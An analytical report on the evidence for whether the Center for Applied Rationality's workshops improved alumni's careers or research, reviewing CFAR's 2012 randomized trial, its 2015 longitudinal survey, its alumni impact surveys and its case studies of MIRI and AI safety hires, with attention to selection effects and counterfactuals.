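# Evidence on whether CFAR workshops improved participants' research or careers

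## What CFAR workshops were meant to do, and what would show that they worked

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches techniques for reasoning, planning and managing one's own motivation, mostly in short residential workshops. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. CFAR (2025) reports about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020, and 1,317 alumni to date. CFAR suspended the workshops early in the pandemic and, apart from some experimental ones in Prague in 2022, did not resume them until late 2025.

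According to its December 2017 impact report, CFAR aimed from the beginning both to train people in rationality and to make some of them more likely to work effectively on the world's most important problems. "Rationality" here covers both forming accurate beliefs and achieving one's goals. CFAR's founders were thinking mainly of the problem of artificial intelligence. According to a New York Times account quoted in Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, kept finding that people struggled to think clearly about the risks of AI. In 2011 Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to do something about that. Trial camps followed in the summers of 2011 and 2012.

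Smith and Galef joined in 2012 for a different reason. They wanted to build a "cause-neutral" organization that would teach people to think without favoring any particular problem for them to work on. Salamon acknowledged this in a December 2016 post for CFAR and counted the confusion over its purpose as her own mistake. She had already announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016) that the organization would now aim explicitly at AI safety. She argued that the work was limited by how well the people doing it could think, alone and together, rather than by how many people endorsed AI safety. Because making AI safe is an unsolved research problem, she thought nobody had opinions worth copying, so CFAR would "spread general-purpose thinking skills, not our current opinions." Salamon told a commenter on CFAR's announcement that ordinary workshops would continue, in part because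 CFAR still needed the revenue.

CFAR also had financial ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. In July 2016 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, the foundation was interested in the workshops mainly because they drew people into the effective altruism community, some of whom might then change their career plans. The foundation had doubts about CFAR's management, and one of its milestones for renewing the grant was that CFAR publish figures on its impact, especially on "significant plan changes" among alumni. This probably helps explain why so much of the later evidence is about participants' careers.

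### The workshops

CFAR's standard workshop, called the mainline workshop, is open to applicants from any field. It lasts four and a half days, from Wednesday evening to Sunday night. About 25 participants sleep in shared rooms and spend more than 12 hours a day in classes and conversation. The price was $3,900 from 2012 to 2020, according to CFAR's announcement of the 2025 workshops. It now ranges from $1,900 to $4,900 depending on income, and includes four coaching calls after the workshop. Financial aid is available, and dissatisfied participants can get a refund. Applicants have a 10- to 15-minute interview, which CFAR describes in its current FAQ as a check of "fit". The median participant is 25 years old.

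In *Why CFAR's Mission?* (2016), Salamon explained that CFAR favored retreats because it had tried classes of one hour, three hours and a day, and people at residential events were far more likely to give high scores when asked whether they were glad they came. She also thought they absorbed the material more deeply. A commenter objected that research on learning favors practice spread over time, and Salamon replied by pointing to the follow-up calls and alumni meetings. The scores are a reasonable guide to what people enjoy, but we can't tell from them which format teaches more.

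Two techniques illustrate what the classes taught. In goal factoring, a person takes something they do, or are thinking of doing, and works out what it is for. CFAR's handbook chapter *Goal Factoring* describes how Smith, who was teaching while also developing CFAR's seminars and commuting between two cities, came to resent the hours he spent grading. He wrote down what grading achieved: feedback for students, a measure of his own teaching, motivation, and a sign that he cared. Then he imagined a magic button that would deliver all of it without any grading. He hesitated to press it, which meant the list was incomplete, so he added to it until he no longer hesitated. Next he brainstormed other ways to reach each goal, including silly ones such as assigning grades at random. He settled on having students solve a problem in black pen, then switch to red and correct their own work against a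 solution on the board. The last step is to picture the new plan vividly and look for reasons it would fail.

Double crux is a technique for working through disagreements. In CFAR's example, one person believes that middle school students should wear uniforms (A) and another believes they shouldn't. They look for a second statement, B, on which they also disagree. The supporter must be ready to drop A if B is false, and the opponent must be ready to accept A if B is true. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. The two now agree that A is true if B is true and false if it isn't, which leaves them with a narrower question that somebody could study. If B is still too vague to check, they look for another statement that their disagreement about B depends on.

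Goal factoring and double crux are both plausible techniques, but neither came with much evidence of its own. The CFAR handbook rates goal factoring as "anecdotally strong", and Sabien wrote in the handbook's chapter *Double Crux* that the method "has yet to receive formal study".

CFAR also ran programs that differed considerably from the mainline workshop. The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), which MIRI funded, was a three-week training for prospective AI safety researchers; in 2015 it ran from 7 to 26 July. AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) began in February 2018 as a joint project of CFAR and MIRI. In a December progress report, CFAR (2019) described the program's purpose as recruiting and training programmers, mathematicians and others with strong technical skills for alignment research, meaning technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Only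 about half of the AIRCS curriculum was rationality material, and the rest was about the alignment problem. Together, AIRCS and MSFP made up about half of CFAR's workshop output in 2018 and 2019.

A result for one program may not hold for another. People who came to AIRCS already had the technical skills and had chosen an event about AI risk, and MIRI used the workshops to get to know candidates it might hire. If MIRI then hired someone, the rationality classes, the alignment lectures, or spending several days in a house with a future employer may have helped. Such a hire is weak evidence about what a nurse or a software developer gets from a mainline workshop. Likewise, a mainline workshop that changed nobody's career would be weak evidence against AIRCS.

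### Four claims

The claim that CFAR workshops work can mean that participants feel and function better afterwards, reason better, change careers, or do better research. Each of these can be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

Feeling better is the easiest outcome to study. Researchers can give participants questionnaires on life satisfaction, anxiety or a sense of control before the workshop and again some months after. There is hardly any way to measure feelings other than self-report. Self-report is weaker evidence of functioning, because people misjudge how productive they are, and someone who has just spent $3,900 and most of a week on a workshop has a motive to think it went well. Income records, finished projects or ratings by colleagues would be stronger evidence.

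If the workshops improved reasoning, alumni should do better on problems that have right answers. Salamon's examples of practice problems included estimating how many minutes one will spend commuting next year, and finding the crux of a disagreement over how many barrels of oil the world sold in 1970. She called CFAR's strategy "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of someone's probabilities as the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Testing alumni this way would cost little and, unlike a questionnaire about well-being, would bear directly on what CFAR set out to teach.

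Career changes are easy to count because they are public and dated. But a new job in AI safety is poor evidence of better reasoning, since people also change jobs when they make friends in a field or hear about an opening in conversation. The new job is a good outcome only if AI safety was the right field for that person. A donor who disliked the 2016 change of focus raised a related concern in a comment on Salamon's follow-up post, arguing that staff who think AI risk is the top priority will be tempted to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that lead people to agree.

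The direct test of whether workshops improved participants' research would have experts judge work from before and after the workshop, without knowing which was which, and compare it with work by similar researchers who did not attend. Short of that, one could look for notable results. When a commenter asked in January 2016 what alumni had found out about the world, Salamon mentioned start-ups and scientific research at MIRI and elsewhere, but knew of no "discoveries of note" yet. CFAR admitted in its 2017 impact report that it could estimate its role in career changes more easily than its role in making people more skilled. For example, it said it had found it difficult to assess how well a September 2016 program had achieved its aim of helping machine learning researchers think more carefully about the effects of AI.

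### What would have happened anyway

Any of the four claims is a claim about cause, so it involves a comparison with something nobody can observe: the same person's life without the workshop. This is the counterfactual. An invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose 100 keen people apply to a workshop, of whom 20 would have entered AI safety anyway. All 100 attend, and 25 enter the field. The workshop accounts for 5 careers, not 25. (Strictly, 5 is the net figure. The workshop might have steered 8 people in and 3 out, and a count of alumni in AI safety jobs would never turn up the 3.)

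Estimating the 20 who would have entered AI safety anyway is harder than counting the 25 who did. The estimate usually comes from a control group of comparable people who did not attend, measured at the same times as those who did. Its accuracy depends mainly on how comparable the two groups are. If the controls are members of the public, almost none of them will enter AI safety, and the workshop will seem to deserve credit for nearly all 25. The gap would mostly be a selection effect, a difference that existed before the workshop and is mistaken for its result.

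CFAR workshops probably have large selection effects. CFAR recommends them to people "considering leaving or upgrading their career", many of whom would have changed jobs that year anyway, and offers scholarships to people already on their way to large impact in important fields. Alumni would therefore look unusual even if the classes did nothing. Choosing attendees by lot from equally willing applicants would solve this, because those admitted and those turned away would initially differ only by chance.

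Chance is still a problem with small groups. In the invented example, with 100 attendees and 100 controls, a gap of 5 careers or more would turn up about four times in ten even if the workshop had no effect. A trial would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to detect a true rise from 20% to 25% by the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect). The workshop group alone would have to include most of the alumni CFAR has ever had. So even a well-run trial at CFAR's scale could easily miss a worthwhile effect on careers.

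Evaluators can also skip the control group and ask people what they would have done otherwise, which takes little effort. CFAR conceded in 2019 that neither its staff nor its participants were much good at predicting what would have happened if they had never met. The answers may still be informative for some people, such as a person with a signed contract elsewhere, who knows a fair amount about what they would have done.

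For outcomes on a scale, such as a life satisfaction score, researchers often report an effect size, d, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). This lets researchers compare results from different questionnaires. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a d of 0.2 would be a gain of 3 points and a d of 0.5 a gain of 7.5. By psychologists' rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Because d measures only the size of a change, without a control group it may include changes that would have happened anyway.

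### The evidence, by date

- 2012: a small randomized trial by CFAR.
- 2014 to 2016: CFAR's before-and-after study of people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015, with a follow-up one year on.
- From 2016: assessments by funders and others outside CFAR.
- May 2016 and June 2017: two CFAR surveys asking alumni about their impact on the world.
- January 2017: CFAR's case studies of its influence on MIRI, on the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies) and on Arbital, an online discussion platform.
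- July 2017: CFAR's interviews with alumni it considered especially high-impact.
- December 2019: CFAR's counts of alignment researchers who had attended a workshop, and of AIRCS graduates who had gone into technical safety research.

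## The randomized trial and the one-year before-and-after study

### The 2012 trial

CFAR appears to have run only one randomized trial of its workshops, and it was small. In the summer of 2012, when the workshops were still trial camps, CFAR randomly admitted 15 of 32 applicants and used the other 17 as a control group. Both groups took a survey before the camps and another about a year later, and asked friends to fill out a survey about them. CFAR also interviewed people about intellectual topics and scored their reasoning, but the scores proved unreliable and it did not repeat the interviews.

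The fullest account of the results is one paragraph in a fundraising post from December 2013. CFAR reported a gain in emotional stability (p = .002), which it measured with two questions about handling stress and getting nervous. It also reported a gain in self-efficacy (p = .007), meaning confidence that one can solve problems and meet challenges. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the workshop had no effect. Income, happiness and exercise did not visibly rise.

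CFAR described the flat results as "non-negligible evidence of absence", which seems fair for very large effects but too strong for modest ones. A simple comparison of 15 people with 17 will usually detect an effect only if it is about one standard deviation or larger. If the camps had raised happiness by 0.3 standard deviations, a trial this size would have had about a one-in-eight chance of detecting it.

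The gains are also hard to interpret because CFAR asked about many outcomes and never said how many. The crudest correction for this multiplies each p-value by the number of outcomes tested. After it, the gain in emotional stability stays significant if there were no more than about 25 outcomes, and the gain in self-efficacy if there were no more than seven. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR's own researcher, Dan Keys (2015), acknowledged that a small sample with many outcomes makes false positives more likely and exaggerates the effects that reach significance. Both traits rose again in that larger study, but self-efficacy rose by only 0.16 and emotional stability by only 0.13. To reach p = .002 with 32 people, the measured gain in emotional stability in 2012 must have been several times larger than 0.13. So the trial probably either exaggerated a small effect or found one that didn't exist.

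CFAR had promised to post the details "soon", including what it called a much larger number of negative results, but two years later it still hadn't. When the larger study came out in December 2015, a member of the 2012 control group commented that the missing data made them trust the new data less. Keys agreed that CFAR should have posted the results, and said the staff hadn't written up the trial because they thought it was too small to be informative. He said he was compiling the results, along with those from a second, nonrandomized comparison group that CFAR had recruited in 2012 from Less Wrong, an online forum about rationality. CFAR does not appear to have published either set of results, or the ratings by friends.

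Participants' ratings in the December 2013 post were much more favorable, averaging 9.3 out of 10 for the question "Are you glad you came?" CFAR also asked 20 randomly chosen alumni who had attended 3 to 18 months earlier, and the 18 who replied averaged 9.6. Like the scores that Salamon cited in favor of retreats, these ratings mostly measure enjoyment. The wording also encourages a positive answer, as one alumnus complained to Keys. The scores are so close to the maximum that they could hardly rise even if a workshop taught twice as much.

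### The 2015 study

For the larger study, Keys surveyed people who attended a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015. A total of 196 people completed a survey about a week before their workshop, and 135 of them (69%) completed another about a year later. Their average age was 27. There was no control group. Keys explained that randomizing would have meant finding people who wanted to come and then keeping them away for a year, and that he could get a much larger sample without it.

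These are the results that bear most directly on work:

| Measure | Effect size (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | < .001 |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | < .001 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | < .001 |
| Work motivation (56% to 63% of working time) | 0.24 | < .05 |
| Work efficiency (65% to 69%, self-rated) | 0.21 | .06 |
| Income over the past year | 0.05 | .35 |
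| Hours worked on the last workday | −0.10 | .32 |

An effect of 0.36 would move an average participant to about the 64th percentile of the group as it was before the workshop. Of the 24 measures Keys listed, 13 improved significantly. If nothing had changed, we would expect about one to reach significance, so luck can't explain the overall pattern. People did report better lives a year later, but it is hard to tell from the study why.

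The gains were mostly in how people rated themselves. The largest effect was on a measure of how regularly people plan out the tasks in a project, think ahead about obstacles, look up what others have done, and finish. Income and hours were also self-reported, but they have definite answers, and neither changed. Keys doubted that longer hours would be an improvement. The income result is more informative because it makes an average rise of more than about 0.15 standard deviations unlikely, and it barely changed when he excluded students. Still, a year is a short time for a better career to raise someone's pay, and a person who leaves a software company for a research nonprofit may well earn less.

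The study also included a few reasoning problems, which come closest to what CFAR set out to teach. People might do better on a problem they had seen before, so Keys gave each one to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. This left about 60 people in each group. Three of the problems tested for well-known errors: misjudging one's own certainty, being swayed by an irrelevant number, and answering differently when a question takes a different form. The participants as a whole showed no statistically significant bias on those three even before the workshop, so there was no detectable bias for the workshop to correct.

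The remaining problem was a puzzle in which Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people say we can't tell, because we don't know whether Anne is married. Half the participants got the puzzle before the workshop, and 34% of them answered correctly, compared with 43% of the other half, who got it afterwards. The difference could easily be chance (p = .31). Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take around 450 people in each group, so the result is close to no evidence in either direction.

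The study didn't measure participants' research output. Keys wrote that CFAR also hoped to improve how accurately people form beliefs and how much good they do, but that neither was a focus of the study. At most, the study supports a claim about how participants feel and function at work, and it leaves open whether any of them did better research.

### Other explanations for the gains

Keys discussed four ways the survey could have shown gains even if the workshops did nothing, and he was candid about most of them.

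People may give survey answers they think sound good. Keys replied that the same person answers both surveys, so any tendency to flatter themselves should mostly cancel out. He added that participants might be just as keen to impress before the workshop, when they were describing themselves to their future teachers. He also pointed out that psychologists had validated many of the scales, finding, for example, that people's scores on the happiness scale correlate with how happy their friends say they are.

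But Keys conceded that this defense fails where the workshop changed people's idea of what a good answer is. CFAR teaches people to plan for obstacles and that emotions can help them reach their goals. Alumni who have learned this may say they do these things more even if they don't. Keys therefore advised putting less weight on those two questions. Planning for obstacles belongs to the measure with the largest effect in the study (0.45), and the question about emotions had the second largest (0.41). Participants also reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 before the workshop. I have the same doubt about this large gain, because four days of classes on techniques may change what people count as a technique.

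Ratings by other people would help settle this. Keys sent surveys to two friends of each participant, before the workshop and about a year after, and wrote that he was nearly done collecting them. CFAR does not seem to have released the results, though as of November 2025 it still promised them on its page about the study.

Dropout could also have inflated the results, because people who got nothing from the workshop may have been less likely to complete the second survey. If the 31% who dropped out did not change at all, every effect shrinks to 69% of its reported size, and the gain in career satisfaction falls from 0.36 to about 0.25. The true effects could be smaller still, as Keys noted, because some of the people who dropped out may have got worse.

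He had two good reasons to think the real loss was smaller, and dropouts probably didn't inflate the results by much. First, people who answer only after several reminders probably resemble those who never answer. Late responders had improved about as much as early ones, apart from the first tenth of respondents, who had improved far more than anyone else. When he extended this trend to the missing people, his overall measure of improvement fell only from 0.54 to 0.51. Second, he kept contacting nonrespondents from the two most recent workshops until 42 of 48 people had answered, and their average was also 0.54.

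The figure of 0.54 is on a different scale from the effects in the table. Keys combined 12 measures, chosen because they had improved significantly, and divided the average change by the standard deviation of the *changes*. The effects in the table are average changes divided by the standard deviation of people's scores before the workshop. Changes usually vary less than scores do, so the same improvement looks bigger when divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The gain in conscientiousness, for example, is 0.24 on the table's scale and about 0.39 on the other. Combining measures also averages out noise, which raises the figure further. An effect of 0.54 can fairly be read as meaning that roughly seven in ten respondents improved on balance. The 24 effects that Keys listed average about 0.17.

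Participants might also have improved over the year without the workshop. Keys cited published research showing that happiness, life satisfaction, emotional stability and extraversion do not generally rise during people's twenties. Conscientiousness does, but by about 0.03 a year, far less than the participants' gain of 0.24. People who sign up for a rationality workshop may be keener than most to improve themselves, so he also looked for signs of steady growth in his own data. Before the workshop, older participants scored hardly any better than younger ones. The gap between the two surveys ranged from 190 to 564 days, and people with longer gaps had not improved more.

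This is decent evidence against slow, steady growth, but much weaker evidence against a burst of change around the time of the workshop. Someone who has decided to sort out their career may book a workshop and start looking for a new job in the same month, and be happier at work six months later whether or not the workshop helped.

A related problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high points to be followed by more ordinary ones. If people book a workshop when they feel stuck, many will feel less stuck a year later even if the workshop has no effect. Agreement with "I feel like my life is stuck" fell by 0.31, and career satisfaction rose by 0.36. These were the two largest changes among the well-being measures, and they are the ones we would expect if people came at a low point in their careers.

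Keys replied that many participants sign up months ahead, which gives them time to recover before the first survey. He also asked CFAR staff, without telling them why, whether participants tend to arrive at a low point (−10) or a high point (+10) in their lives. The five who answered gave +3, −4, +3, −2 and +2, an average of +0.4, and all stressed that they were guessing. This is very weak evidence. Comparing people who booked months ahead with people who booked at the last minute would have been a better check, since regression to the mean should produce larger gains in the second group.

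### The case for a comparison group

Several readers on Less Wrong thought Keys had given up on controls too easily. One pointed out that a comparison group doesn't have to be random, and said CFAR could have surveyed people who wanted to attend but had a scheduling conflict. Keys replied that there were too few of them. He had considered surveying Less Wrong users, newsletter subscribers or rejected applicants, but decided against it. He asked whether the commenter would have much more confidence in the results if such a group had shown little or no change. The commenter thought people interested in CFAR would probably work as a comparison group, because they too would be looking for ways to improve themselves, but first wanted to see how similar the groups were at the start.

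Comparing participants with newsletter subscribers would have been a useful check on ordinary self-improvement, but not on timing, because people can subscribe for years without being at a turning point. Rejected applicants are a better comparison on timing, since they applied at a similar moment to those admitted, though CFAR presumably rejected them for reasons that might also affect how they fared. The organizers of an earlier trial camp had already surveyed applicants who passed the first screening but not the last, and had noted who came closest to getting in. Such near misses have gone unused elsewhere too. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that none of 17 programs had published a follow-up of rejected applicants.

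The study's lack of a control group still causes confusion. In February 2026 an attendee wrote in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* that the 0.36 gain in career satisfaction was impressive next to antidepressants, which typically achieve about 0.3 over placebo. A commenter objected that the CFAR study had no placebo or control group, and the attendee agreed. Patients on a placebo often improve a good deal, and a drug trial subtracts that improvement before it reports an effect. Keys could not make a similar subtraction, so the 0.36 may include improvement that the workshop didn't cause.

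### Standard measures

After CFAR's 2017 impact report, the post *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* questioned the report's reliance on a count of alumni whose expected impact had increased, which depended on people judging in hindsight what the workshop had done for them. The poster, who did not yet know about the 2015 study, thought it would be more reliable to ask people about their present personality before and after a workshop, or to give them Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. Other organizations use these measures, so CFAR could compare its results with theirs.

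Keys answered that CFAR was still collecting measures like those in the 2015 study, but saw them mainly as a "sanity check on whether the workshop is doing something". He said they were little help in improving the classes because results took months, a single workshop had too few participants to give a clear signal, and CFAR could not tell which class had caused a change in conscientiousness. He also doubted that Raven's Matrices would measure what CFAR taught, because a person might become a brilliantly resourceful problem solver and still get the same score. Another commenter added that attempts to train the kind of intelligence the test measures had nearly all failed.

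Keys was probably right about Raven's Matrices, but the poster had a good reason to want a performance test, because it is harder to pass one by giving the answer that sounds best. Before-and-after surveys without a control group are also a poor sanity check. Keys said he was analyzing a couple more years of data. CFAR does not appear to have published that analysis, so the 2015 figures remain its most recent public results on these measures.

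## CFAR's alumni surveys, case studies and counts of alignment researchers

From 2016, CFAR published less about how participants felt and more about what they went on to do. It had promised Open Philanthropy such figures in *Metrics and Milestones*, and its other donors also cared about what participants went on to do. In a late 2025 fundraising post for CFAR, Salamon wrote that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. CFAR therefore had a financial reason to find that its alumni were going into AI safety, and its own staff counted how many did.

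### The alumni survey

CFAR sent a survey to all its alumni in May 2016 and a longer version in June 2017. Respondents said whether they thought CFAR had led them to do more good and, if so, described what had changed in their lives and how CFAR had contributed. Staff then judged whether each person's current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. CFAR counted anyone who met all three criteria as having an "increase in expected impact" (IEI).

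A path could qualify based on what someone might achieve later, as long as they were taking concrete steps. The standard for donors was more definite. They needed to have given $5,000 to effective charities, $5,000 more than before, and $5,000 more than they would have given without CFAR. A plan to give 5% of their income could also count.

Of the 894 alumni CFAR had in June 2017, staff identified 159 with an IEI, or 18%. CFAR sorted them by their main type of work:

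| Main type of work | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donating to effective altruist organizations or causes | 32 |
| On a path to technical AI safety, with no job or track record in it yet | 28 |
| Other effective altruist work, or on a path to it | 27 |
| Effective altruist and AI organizations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| Working at or with MIRI | 15 |
| Working with CFAR or two related summer programs | 13 |
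| Other | 8 |

Few of these people were alignment researchers. Even if everyone at MIRI and the other effective altruist and AI organizations had been one, the total would be 34, less than 4% of alumni. The real number must be lower, because those organizations included GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. It is odd to count the 13 people who went to work with CFAR or the summer programs, since a new CFAR instructor benefits the world only if CFAR's workshops already do some good.

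About half the alumni never filled out the survey, and staff had too little information to assess roughly a quarter of those who did. CFAR counted nearly everyone in both groups as having no IEI. The 159 are roughly 35% of respondents, so the total would be over 300 if non-respondents had IEIs at the same rate. Their rate was probably lower, because people whose careers changed after a workshop have more reason to answer questions about it. Still, 159 may well be too low as a count of people who would have met the criteria. It is more likely to be too high as a count of people whose paths CFAR changed, because CFAR asked people to explain in hindsight how it had helped them.

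Keys, who wrote the report, also found that 32% of alumni who were involved in effective altruism or the rationality community before their workshop had an IEI, compared with 14% of the rest. In the IEI group, 35% had volunteered for CFAR or attended an alumni workshop since April 2015, compared with 7% of other respondents. Keys warned that such differences need not be causal, since enthusiasts may both come back more often and achieve more. Staff may also have contributed to the differences by choosing whom to encourage. Salamon recalled in 2025 that when she decided which participants to give attention to and invite back, she mostly considered whether they might do good AI safety work, donate, or help organize and spread the community.

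CFAR's comparison of its programs has the same problem. Staff rated the size of each IEI from 0.1 to 10, and found that a participant in a special AI program such as MSFP gained about 3.3 times as much as a participant in a mainline workshop. That figure averages an estimate of 3.7, which gives every program a person attended full credit for their IEI, and one of 2.9, which credits only the first program. Neither estimate adjusts for who attended, and a training for prospective AI safety researchers attracts people already close to a career in the field. CFAR still used the result in a fundraising appeal, excerpted in its *Updates Archive*. Two months before AIRCS began, its executive director, Pete Michaud, told donors in that appeal that "a disproportionate amount of our impact" came from the special programs.

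### Interviews with the most successful alumni

In July 2017 CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for 20-minute interviews. It left out people whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR, and chose people to whom CFAR had plausibly made a difference. Two declined or didn't respond. CFAR dropped another five because CFAR seemed to have had little effect on their paths, which left 22.

CFAR had picked these 27 people partly because its influence looked plausible, but it changed its mind about five of them after looking more closely. If the same share of the survey's 159 cases failed a closer look, about 130 would remain. The share that failed might well be larger, since many alumni had given few details in the survey.

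The interviews were better designed than the survey. Staff asked each person what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. People could flatter themselves by saying they would have done valuable things anyway, which gave CFAR less credit, whereas in most surveys the polite answer is that the workshop helped. Interviewers also asked about other influences and for specifics, such as which conversation at a workshop had mattered. These questions probably made the answers less generous to CFAR, though people still had to guess what they would have done without it.

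Staff then estimated how much each person's work was worth and how much of the credit belonged to CFAR. They judged that for 13 of the 22, the increase in expected impact was worth at least as much as a new hire at an effective altruist organization. Outsiders can't check these estimates, because CFAR kept the profiles private to protect the people in them. Twelve of the 22 qualified mainly because of work that CFAR expected them to do later.

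The most useful finding is that all 12 people CFAR profiled for their work on AI safety, nine of them in technical roles, knew about the subject before attending a workshop. For eight of them, it was already a major focus. Staff had also recognized most of the 22 as especially promising when they first arrived. So if CFAR helped these 12 people become AI safety workers, it did so by getting people who already knew about the problem to enter the field, or to enter it sooner. To measure that effect, we would need to know how many equally interested people entered the field without a workshop.

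Other programs have the same problem. MATS, which trains alignment researchers, found that 30% of its alumni would have taken part without a stipend. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so the results a program reports may come from whom it selected rather than from its effect on them.

Well-timed help can still matter to someone who is already interested. Benya Fallenstein had done research with MIRI while at the University of Vienna, and MIRI had discussed a job, but leaving a PhD program felt untenable. Shortly after a July 2013 workshop, Fallenstein talked it through with a CFAR staff member, using goal factoring among other techniques. They worked out why leaving felt so bad, and Fallenstein saw that the drawbacks could be fixed and went to work for MIRI. This is good evidence of a real effect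 because the account describes a specific obstacle and how it was resolved, though it is also one of CFAR's best cases.

CFAR looked only at successes, so it could not find people it had harmed. It acknowledged that some alumni might have done high-impact work if they had never attended a workshop, and that its method would tend to miss them.

### Did the workshops improve research?

The only evidence on research itself is a set of estimates by the people concerned, in case studies that CFAR published in January 2017. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, estimated that his staff's gains in personal effectiveness from CFAR accounted for 5–10% of MIRI's research output. MIRI had six research fellows at the time, so this is like adding between a third and two-thirds of a researcher. Soares cited double crux as an example, which he thought helped researchers work together. He knew the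 research well, but he was estimating the value of a close partner organization, and the case studies include no record of output before and after.

Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's research on machine learning and later criticized CFAR publicly, estimated that CFAR, including its alumni events and contacts, had made her 15–20% more productive. When she got stuck, for example, she used an introspection technique called Focusing and asked herself questions such as "Why do I even think this is possible?" The thoughts that came up often got her moving again. A workshop could plausibly help with research this way, but anyone would find it hard to tell a gain of 15% from one of 5%, or from none. Keys's 2015 participants rated their efficiency at work about 6% higher a year after their workshops, but he couldn't rule out chance.

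Time saved is easier to estimate. Scott Garrabrant was a mathematics graduate student who had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems when he attended MSFP in 2015. He had a year left and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. After the program he committed to MIRI, finished his PhD in five months and joined in December. His best guess was that he would otherwise have joined half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc. He was primarily responsible for MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares considered it MIRI's most important result in five years, so half a year of Garrabrant's time is valuable. But Garrabrant mainly credited the program with surrounding him with people who got him excited about MIRI and encouraged him to graduate early. That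 benefit has more to do with the people there than with reasoning techniques.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, believed that ways of thinking she had practiced at CFAR and in the wider rationality community had made her more willing to switch projects and advisors in the fourth year of her PhD. She thought the switch helped her finish at least a year sooner. None of the case studies compares the quality of anyone's research before and after a workshop.

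### Why one career counts as a fraction

Patrick LaVictoire attended a CFAR workshop in 2012, while he was choosing between academia and a job as a data scientist, and joined MIRI in 2015. He guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, but said he didn't expect to be well calibrated on such questions.

Suppose that of ten people in his position, three would join MIRI without CFAR and six would join with it. A count of alumni on MIRI's staff would include all six, but CFAR would be responsible for only three, so it would have added half a career for each person counted. Taylor put the chance that she would never have joined MIRI without CFAR at 10–50%. She therefore counts as between a tenth and a half of an extra career, plus any time she would have lost by joining later.

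Hiring a researcher doesn't always increase the total number of researchers, since someone else might have taken the job. Soares argued that MIRI was short of suitable people between 2013 and 2016, so if one of its researchers hadn't joined, it would most likely have had a smaller team. That is a good reason not to discount the MIRI hires further, but it may not apply to larger employers with many applicants.

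CFAR's share of the credit for an outcome shrinks quickly when its influence is indirect. Four of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute were alumni, and one of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, called CFAR "instrumental" in its founding. The institute organized a conference in January 2015 that led to a $10 million grant from Elon Musk for AI safety research. According to the case study, CFAR workshops had strengthened Boston's rationality community, which supplied the institute with volunteers and one of its founders, Krakovna. But three of the founders had worked together on a conference in 2011, and Krakovna thought some of them would most likely have started a similar project anyway. If, without CFAR, there was a 50% chance that the Boston community would have been too weak to help, a 50% chance that a weak community would have meant no institute, and a 50% chance that no institute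 would have meant no grant, then CFAR would deserve an eighth of the credit for the grant. These percentages are invented, but people who tell stories like this tend to give CFAR much more credit than that.

### Arbital

All four members of the team behind Arbital, an online discussion platform, were CFAR alumni, and all said that CFAR had played a substantial part in leading them to the project. In January 2017 CFAR wrote that Arbital had the potential for "a substantial impact on public discourse".

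A year later the project had failed. Its co-founder Alexei Andreev (2018) wrote in *Arbital postmortem* that the team built a system for questions and answers but had trouble testing it, "since nobody was using the platform". He also thought he and Yudkowsky, who advised the project, could have sped up development by about 25% if they had prioritized features better.

Most start-ups fail, so Arbital's failure is weak evidence about the quality of its founders' thinking. It matters more for how CFAR counted impact. Before Arbital, Andreev and Stephanie Zolayvar had both worked at Google to earn money to give away, Andreev mainly to MIRI. Zolayvar's best guess was that without CFAR she would still be doing something similar. Eric Rogstad thought he would be in an ordinary software job, donating 10% of his income. If CFAR helped to move these three from donating to Arbital, the donations they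 would otherwise have made are a cost of its influence. Under the rules of the 2017 survey, staff could have counted all three as successes based on what Arbital might become, and CFAR has published no update on how such cases turned out.

### Alignment researchers who had attended

In December 2019, CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at five organizations: MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these researchers, 38 (58%) had attended "a workshop of some sort", and workshops seemed to have had a "non-trivial causal role" in the careers of at least 15 of the 66 (23%).

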